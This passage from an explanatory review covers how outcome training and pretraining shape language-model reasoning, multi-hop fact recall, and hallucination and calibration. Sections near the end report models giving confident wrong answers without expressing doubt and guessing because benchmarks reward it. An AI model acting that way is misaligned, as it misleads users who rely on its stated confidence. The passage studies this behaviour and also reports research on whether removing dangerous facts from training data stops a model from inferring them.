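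Other training methods have also extended what models can solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained version had solved. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for agents, whose best score in two attempts after training beat the starting model's best in sixteen. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, rather than on outcomes, can also extend a model. Yue and colleagues found that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate well above the base model's at every number of tries they tested.

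### What changes in the answers

Some of the measured gain from outcome training has little to do with reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics base model on a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, compared with 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems. The base model could already solve nearly all of the sail problem, and the official answer was slightly wrong. The model's scores also rose in number theory and geometry, which one such problem can hardly have taught it.

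Even without a reward, a training term that only encouraged varied output raised accuracy to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in these experiments to the model learning to present its answers properly, though training on the sail problem added some further gain. The effect also depends on the model. A chat-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the same problem.

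Du and colleagues separated gains in formatting from gains in correctness, using a small chat-tuned model. A short run of outcome training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, but raised the share that were correct in any format only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Much longer training raised the share correct in any format to about 41%, so reasoning also improved, but more slowly than formatting.

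If the rest of the gain came only from making likely answers likelier, power sampling should be able to produce it without further training. This method draws answers in proportion to a power of their original probability. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues applied it to the 4-billion-parameter base model, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the outcome-trained model's 84.4%. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained chat-tuned models to sharpen their own probabilities and also found limited gains. Rewarding correct answers worked better.

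In their main experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran the base model and its trained version on the same partly written answer and compared each model's most likely next token. When the two differed, they used the trained model's token; otherwise, they sampled the next token from the base model as usual. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from outcome training.

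The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent means the trained model intervened about 250 times in each. Every intervention also changed what the base model wrote afterwards. In a sample of answers that became correct, about three-quarters of the changes were ordinary rewordings. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to copy the trained model's habit of pausing to check, cut accuracy to 4.5%. Starting with the same "Alright" but using the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%.

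The base model could evidently do most of the work once it was steered. Outcome training seems to have improved its judgement about what to write at particular moments, which adds something even if every individual step was already familiar. But as Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the steered answers do not show that the base model could have found the same solutions alone, because two models produced them together.

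### How much credit pretraining deserves

In a trivial sense, a language model already has the ability to solve any problem before outcome training, because it gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any proof by chance. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* therefore compares models on what they can solve with a large but finite amount of computing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen reliability. If the threshold is 50%, a problem that the model solves on 2% of tries counts as unsolved.

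Whether a 2% chance of a correct answer is useful depends on how hard it is to check the answers. A programmer with good automatic tests can run 256 tries and keep one that passes, but a doctor with 256 different treatment plans, five of them right, is no better off without a way to tell which five. A nonzero chance of a correct answer becomes a usable ability once there is a checker or training that makes the right answer common.

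A model's ability to recall facts comes almost entirely from pretraining. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, while specifying a founding year takes several, and the model gets no reward until it happens to guess the year. Outcome training would therefore be an extremely slow way to teach a model about thousands of obscure institutions. It may still help the model search its memory or rule out a bad answer.

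How much of a trained model's reasoning performance comes from pretraining depends on the test. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model scored 10.2%, about two-fifths of the 25.1% scored by a version with outcome training. On the easier MATH-500, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' base model had 84% of the trained score. Worked examples in the prompt can close most of the remaining gap on easy problems. It is fair to credit pretraining with roughly half of a small model's single-try success on hard mathematics and most of it on easier mathematics. The division is loose because the two kinds of training depend on each other. Without pretraining, a model would produce random text and almost never give a correct answer for outcome training to reward.

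Pretraining and outcome training may well contribute in different proportions in frontier models. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, a fiftieth of DeepSeek's largest. Developers can also give a frontier model much longer outcome training and choose problems at the edge of its ability, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that such training extended what a model could do. When a frontier model solves a problem that takes pages of reasoning, pretraining probably supplied most of the facts and standard methods, but outcome training may account for much of its success in combining them.

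## Combining facts that were learned separately

Suppose a model reads in one document that Russ is married to Hay, and in another that Hay was born in a town called Showing. A person who remembered both facts could easily say where Russ's spouse was born, but a language model that can recall each fact separately often fails unless it first writes down who the spouse is. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question because answering it takes two look-ups. They call Hay the bridge because Hay appears in both facts but not in the question.

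Part of the difficulty comes from how pretraining works. Training on the first document makes "Hay" more probable after words about Russ's marriage, and training on the second makes "Showing" more probable after words about Hay's birth. Neither makes "Showing" more probable after words about Russ, and training never tests the model on a conclusion that requires both documents.

### Facts that work in one direction

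Models can even have trouble with a single fact if a question reverses its order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 base models (trained them further on a small set of texts) on invented facts about fictional people, each in 30 wordings. Some texts put the description before the name, as in "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." For these people, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For people whose names came first in the training text, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no more probability than a random name.

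Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a chat-tuned model, on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Chat tuning may have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss private individuals, but base models from the Llama-1 family were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting later words from earlier ones, so a sentence that names Russ before Hay gives no practice at recalling Russ from Hay. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. To fix this, they trained on every text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The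 Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that remedies of this kind seem to make a model store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the model has learned a second fact and still does not derive one direction from the other.

The question about Russ's spouse runs in the same direction as both training sentences, so the reversal curse can't explain why models fail it.

### Two hops from memory

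The example of Russ, Hay and Showing comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024). They invented 693 such trios and fine-tuned four chat-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. The test used the other 243. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

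The models did better than chance if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. They also had some success when only one fact was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B which programming language a fictional person liked, then asked what year that language was released. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. It knew about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so it joined a little under a third of the pairs it could have joined. This shows that a model can join facts internally, because no training document could have contained the combined answer.

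Questions about real facts are harder to interpret, because a model that says where a famous singer's spouse was born may have read a sentence containing the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when they were linked by a country, but only 5% of the time when they were linked by a year. A plausible reason is that ordinary writing often uses countries as links, in phrases such as "the capital of her home country", and hardly ever uses years that way.

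Models from 2026 still have this weakness. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They switched off reasoning modes, removed questions with obvious shortcuts, and used only questions for which a model knew every separate fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and irrelevant facts mixed in, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. The models could evidently combine facts, but did so much less well when they had to recall them first.

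*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two older models answering a standard set of multi-hop questions from memory. Among questions for which the model knew every separate fact, the base model GPT-J correctly answered 44% with two hops, 27% with three and 19% with four, while Llama 3 8B answered 59%, 41% and 41%. The four-hop scores are higher than those of the much larger models in the ImplicitHop test, probably in part because this set contains more shortcuts.

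These tests don't show how much pretraining contributes, because the strongest models have all had later training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested 8-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained on a trillion tokens and given no further training. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then matched each of three new people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to say when one of the new people was born. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. DeepSeek and Kimi do far better at comparable tasks, but they are also much larger and trained on much more text, so the difference can't be attributed to later training alone.

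### Why the second look-up fails

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order. To answer the question about Russ at once, it has to work out "Hay" in some layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored only in earlier layers, the model cannot go back to look it up.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found evidence of this sequence in real models, using questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They copied the model's internal state from one layer into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. On questions that a 40-layer Llama 2 model answered correctly, the bridge (John Lennon in this example) first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the answer (Yoko Ono) at about layer 17.

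They then took questions that a model got wrong even though it had learned both facts, and copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the layers in between could process it again. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Choosing which layers to use for each question required knowing the answer, so the result is evidence for the explanation but not a practical fix.

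The order of the layers can't be the whole problem, however. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered at random through the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and models should answer about half the questions. Their models did no better than chance. Forcing the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the layers just above didn't help either.

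They suggested that the form of the bridge also matters. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a state from which it can output "Hay", but to look up Hay's birthplace, it may need the different state it is in when it reads "Hay". *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea by teaching chat-tuned models altered facts, such as a new citizenship for a real person. The models could state the new citizenship 97–100% of the time. But when asked who was head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time, compared with 51–55% when both facts came from their earlier training. They often named the old country's leader or replied with the new country.

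Shi then replaced the model's internal state for "that person's country" with its state when reading the new country's name in a neutral sentence. In one version of the test, this change alone raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Training models to produce that state themselves raised accuracy on the main test to 62–71%, higher than for facts they had known all along. The second fact had been available throughout, but the models had stored the first in a form that let them state it without being able to use it. This is strong evidence about facts added by fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about pretrained facts, which the models also failed to combine about half the time.

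Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that a model needs to see each fact combined with others during training before it can combine that fact itself. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on such questions to as much as 76% for those people, but it stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. The models had apparently learned particular associations rather than a general method of combining facts.

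Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, propose an explanation based on their own small models. When a fact appears only by itself in training, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. The upper layers are never trained to start from a bridge and look up something new. Sending the result through the same layers a second time removed the problem in their tests. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the second pass receives the bridge as if it were an ordinary input word.

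Whether large models work through longer chains in such an orderly way is less clear. Liu and colleagues found the expected sequence for two hops, but with three or four the final answer was sometimes readable before the bridges were. They suggest that early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once and later layers select among them, which would also explain why a model can sometimes guess the end of a chain without working through the middle. Learning to work through longer chains appears to take much more training data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that, for small models trained on invented facts, the data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers required grew in proportion to it.

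### Writing the bridge down

Step-by-step prompting replaces one difficult two-hop question with two easy ones. If the model writes "Russ is married to Hay" before answering, "Hay" becomes part of its input, in the same form as in its training data. Every layer, starting from the first, can then process the name, and the model only has to recall where Hay was born, which it can already do.

Each step can still go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole chain of k steps right with probability p^k. At 90% per step, it gets a four-step chain right about 66% of the time.

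*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much writing out steps helps models answer 967 four-hop questions, each with some arithmetic and four possible answers. One question asks which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and the model has to work out that number by counting. GPT-5.4 scored 49% when it answered directly and 71% when it wrote out its steps. Averaged over the models tested, writing steps raised scores by about 22 points when a model could answer all four component questions separately. The gain disappeared when the model got three of them wrong, because writing steps can't supply facts the model lacks.

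### Facts inferred from scattered hints

In some experiments, models have combined information from many documents without writing out any reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether removing a dangerous fact from the training data would be enough to keep a model from learning it if hints remained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a chat-tuned model, on statements of the distance or direction between known cities and a hidden one, "City 50337". The hidden city was Paris, but no statement identified it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. They trained each model on five hidden cities, with roughly 5,000 statements per city.

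The models were then asked which city the label stood for, and they gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also put 57% of their probability on the correct typical local food in a list that included foods from neighbouring countries. In another task, models saw only the results of individual coin flips. Of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, 22 distinguished a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance. Telling those two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

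A difference in training probably explains why models could combine scattered hints but failed to combine a pair of plain facts in the two-hop questions. Treating City 50337 as Paris makes thousands of distances easier to predict, so training rewards the model for working out the hidden fact, but linking Russ to Showing makes neither of the two original sentences easier to predict. No experiment has compared the two cases directly.

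Models learned simple functions such as x + 14 from examples, but struggled with more complicated ones and with data that mixed two functions without naming either. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because the hints in ordinary pretraining text would be more varied and surrounded by irrelevant material. They thought the variety might also help, though.

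### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that fails at a task may lack the knowledge it needs, or may have it and not use it. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, tried to distinguish these cases using pairs of patents with very similar wording. Patent examiners had accepted each patent as a distinct invention, so the two in a pair were different. Llama 3.1 8B, a chat-tuned model, wrongly judged about 70% of 5,000 pairs to be the same.

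The researchers then had the model write six questions about each patent, asking for background that would help tell the two apart. The questions ranged from what a component does to what the invention is for. Putting only the questions in the prompt reduced the errors slightly. Adding the model's own answers reduced them much more, even though this brought in no outside information. Answers drawn from scientific papers reduced them further, but by less than the model's own answers had. Most of the recoverable errors therefore seemed to come from the model not applying knowledge it already had.

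The correct answer was "different" for every pair, so anything that made the model more inclined to say "different" would have raised its score, even if it didn't understand the patents any better. Some of the models tested did tend to answer "yes" or "no" however the question was worded. The exact split between missing and unused knowledge is therefore uncertain, and presumably varies with the model and the field.

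Simple questions were the most useful. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did best with questions generated by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and worse with questions from a 405-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's questions were mostly about what things were or what they were for. Asking several basic questions first may help a model apply what it knows more than asking one sophisticated question.

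All this limits what breadth can do by itself. A model that has stored a million facts has about 500 billion possible pairs of them, and pretraining doesn't systematically check those pairs for consequences. Occasionally a connection helps the model predict the training text, as with the hidden city, or the text already contains it. Otherwise, two related facts can remain unconnected in the same network until a user asks the right question or a program works systematically through pairs of fields. A model that writes out its steps will usually find where Russ's spouse was born once someone asks, but the hard part of finding an undiscovered link between two sciences may be knowing to ask about it.

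## Why models that produce new truths also produce errors

To state an undiscovered link between two fields, a model has to write something that isn't in any of its training documents, and most of the new sentences it could write are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that for certain kinds of fact, a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods, even if all its training data is true. The minimum rate of falsehoods depends on how many facts appeared only once in that data.

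### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nothing else in the training text implies. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody could work that out without reading the post. By contrast, anyone who knows how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared.

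The first step is to estimate how many of the facts in future text will be new to the model. Suppose the model was trained on 1,000 documents with one arbitrary fact in each, and 200 of those facts are monofacts, which appear exactly once in the training data. A document picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of containing a fact that appears in none of the other 999. The next document to be written is in much the same position, so about 20% of future facts should be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and with enough documents it works for any distribution of facts.

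The second step uses calibration. Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Unseen statements make up 20% of new text, so a model that gave them a total probability of zero would be miscalibrated. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements it has never seen. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because correcting such a mismatch would lower the penalty for bad predictions.

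Finally, the model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true. There are vastly more lunches that Alexa Wilkins didn't have last Tuesday than lunches she did, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ M − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents n, c is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of facts and H is the number of possible falsehoods. With a billion documents, the last term is about 0.0002. Kalai and Vempala also showed that a nearly calibrated model need not hallucinate much more often than M, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

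### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and no errors. Real training text is full of errors, so a real model would probably do worse. The most restrictive assumption is regularity: after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in real text. Das and Srivastava explain in *Innovation* (2026) that if unseen statements need not be equally common, the allowance subtracted from M grows with the number of training documents, and with enough documents the bound no longer rules anything out.

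The proof gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Most books and articles appear in many lists and bibliographies, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity could be the cause. This fits the explanation Smith and colleagues gave for the same kind of error, which is that stored facts interfere with each other.

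Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that it broadly held, but the size of each effect varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The formula is therefore better for explaining where errors come from than for predicting how many a particular model will make.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The paper uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of false statements in the model's own output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a mixture of half true and half random false statements, after small corrections. In this sense, producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising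 them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The original bound is too weak to give that figure. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound would subtract 300 × F/H, or about 0.8, which is more than any plausible M. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), replaces that term with 2/364, or about 0.005. With a billion training examples, another correction subtracts about 0.005 more, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 19% for a calibrated model.

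Errors are not inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none, though it would predict text terribly. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat-tuned model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Plausible candidates and arbitrary falsehoods

Taken literally, the regularity assumption also makes discovery very unlikely, because a model that can't distinguish between unseen statements has a negligible chance of producing a true one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) applies the assumption to only some unseen statements. In science, known facts make some new claims much more plausible than others. A chemist who knows thousands of oxides can tell a likely formula from a random string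 of elements without being sure that the compound exists.

They therefore divide unseen statements into candidates, which the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle, and arbitrary statements, which are almost all false. Given the training data, each candidate's probability of being true lies between two limits, α and β. A discovery is any true candidate, important or not.

Let g be the chance that a candidate the model actually writes is true. For every candidate, one expects g discoveries and 1 − g errors, so

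discoveries / errors among candidates = g / (1 − g).

At g = 0.5, the model makes one error per discovery. At g = 0.1, it makes nine.

The number of discoveries also depends on how much of the model's output is new and how much of that is plausible. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the share of unseen output that consists of arbitrary statements the leakage, ρ. If the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, the bounds come to roughly

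α(1 − ρ)(M − c) ≤ expected share of output that is discoveries ≤ β(M + c).

The upper bound limits what any model trained on such data could discover, and the lower bound is what a given model should discover. Both assume that the model doesn't give candidate statements the same probabilities as statements in its training data.

Suppose that 20% of the training facts are monofacts, the model is perfectly calibrated and every candidate has a 10% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 statements, about 800 repeat something from the training data and 200 are new. Their make-up depends on the leakage:

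| Leakage | Candidates | Discoveries | Errors among candidates | Arbitrary falsehoods | Errors per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 19 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 18 | 180 | 99 |

Doubling the share of monofacts would double both discoveries and errors, leaving the ratio in the last column unchanged. To improve the ratio, a model has to leak less or choose candidates that are more likely to be true. But a candidate that is almost certain to be true is usually a small step from what people already know. As with repeated sampling, whether nine errors per discovery is a good rate depends on how much work it takes to check the candidates.

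### Tests with new materials and edited DNA

To test whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's outcome-trained gpt-oss-20b and Google's chat-tuned gemma-3-12b-it. They varied the monofacts in the fine-tuning data, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

In the materials task, the prompt listed the elements in a compound, some desired properties and the geometry of its crystal, but not which atom was where, and the model had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. A monofact here was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged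 from 0% to 100%.

gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 tries for 21.3% of the test materials with no monofacts, 22.5% with half monofacts, and 27.8% with only monofacts. The increase from none to half is too small to distinguish from noise, so the benefit is clear only at the upper end. Without the crystal geometry, the scores were lower (13.9% with no monofacts and 20.6% with only monofacts), but the gain was about the same.

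In the genomics task, a model was given a stretch of DNA 200 bases long and had to propose a single edit that would change gene-regulating activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. A training sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other. Discoveries again increased with the share of monofacts, for both models and with either one try or 16.

To check whether monofacts were simply a proxy for variety in the training data, Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of different element sets at 5,000 and varied how many appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the share of monofacts. The model found more materials at every monofact share when it reasoned for longer, but the trend remained. Training on the same examples three or five times removed the trend. It also made the models less well calibrated, especially with many monofacts,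 as the bounds would suggest.

Discoveries and errors were less tightly linked than the theory suggests. On unused materials from the same 2024 copy of the database, gpt-oss-20b produced more new formulas as monofacts increased, and both discoveries and errors went up. The main result comes from the 2025 materials, where 98–99% of the model's formulas were new whatever the training set. The extra discoveries there replaced errors and can't have come from a larger supply of new formulas. More monofacts may have made the model better at choosing candidates, which would be more useful than producing more of them. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover test materials that differ so much from the training set.

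The ability hardly transferred between fields. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on DNA alone and gave it the materials task, it found far fewer materials, and the share of monofacts in the DNA data made no difference. When they trained it on both materials and DNA, monofacts in the DNA data generally helped, though unevenly, and the best mixture did slightly better than materials alone. Rare examples from one science do not seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries. The model also needs to have learned what a plausible candidate looks like in the target field.

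Nobody knows α and β for a real field such as immunology, so the theory can't yet give an expected number of errors per discovery. Exact matching also undercounts successes, since a different formula might meet the same requirements.

### Calibration before and after chat tuning

In Kalai and Vempala's proof, calibration describes how often a model writes each statement compared with how often people do. Most experiments instead measure how well a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. A model that says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low may be well calibrated in this second sense. But it is no longer calibrated in the first sense, because people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. The *Nature* paper argues that a model that behaves as people want should therefore be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Losing the second kind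 of calibration has no such benefit, because users can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, including forecasts of experiments.

Base models' confidence is surprisingly accurate. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking each question 50 times and grouping answers that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 answers amounted to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

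Their explanation again starts from the training penalty. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could lower its penalty by making its most probable answer slightly less probable in those cases. Training should find this easy improvement if the model can estimate at the start how likely it is to reach each answer. It can't do this in a long calculation, and base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was often right even when it made up a modest share of the 50 answers.

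Further training often makes models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and one tuned only to imitate example answers were much better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference tuning. This fits their explanation, since only preference tuning departed from the pretraining penalty.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 for the tuned models used as chatbots. Most of the increase came from the tuning itself, and about 3 points came from the chat format. The gap grew much more for some models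 than for others, rising from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters but from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

The tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

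Tuning may distort the information about confidence without destroying it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. This flattens the model's probabilities by raising them to a power of 1/2.5, the reverse of power sampling. The same temperature worked for every test, but the experiment was quick, and heavier outcome training might do damage that a single adjustment can't undo.

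Most users never see these probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, so the wording was only a weak guide to accuracy. When a question left out something essential, such as which person it was about, the models usually asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 6% of the answers began by noting the gap or stating an assumption.

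### Tests that reward guessing

Models still invent birthdays, even though later training can teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, as it does for a student in an exam without negative marking. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess. The *Nature* paper reviewed ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

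The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how sure it must be before answering.

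Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy can be misleading. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

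The *Nature* paper also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four larger outcome-trained models. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, it gave no answer. One can work out the following shares, to within a point or so, from the accuracies and penalised scores that the paper gives for February 2026:

| SimpleQA (%) | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
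|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. This supports the argument about incentives but doesn't prove that test scores caused the guessing. Stating the penalty in the question did not stop the guessing. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 and no check, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

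### Accuracy and abstention in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test that separately measures whether models can recall facts in fields such as law, health and engineering, and whether they hold back when they can't. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer doesn't change the score. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, rather than by the number it answered.

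At the launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while the Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

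Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which, together with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 appears to have learned more of the answers, or at least to guess more of them correctly, but an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to be right. All of these models have had extensive further training, so their willingness to decline questions is weak evidence of how base models behave.

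A model can easily get a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' ranking was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Models that small store few rare facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

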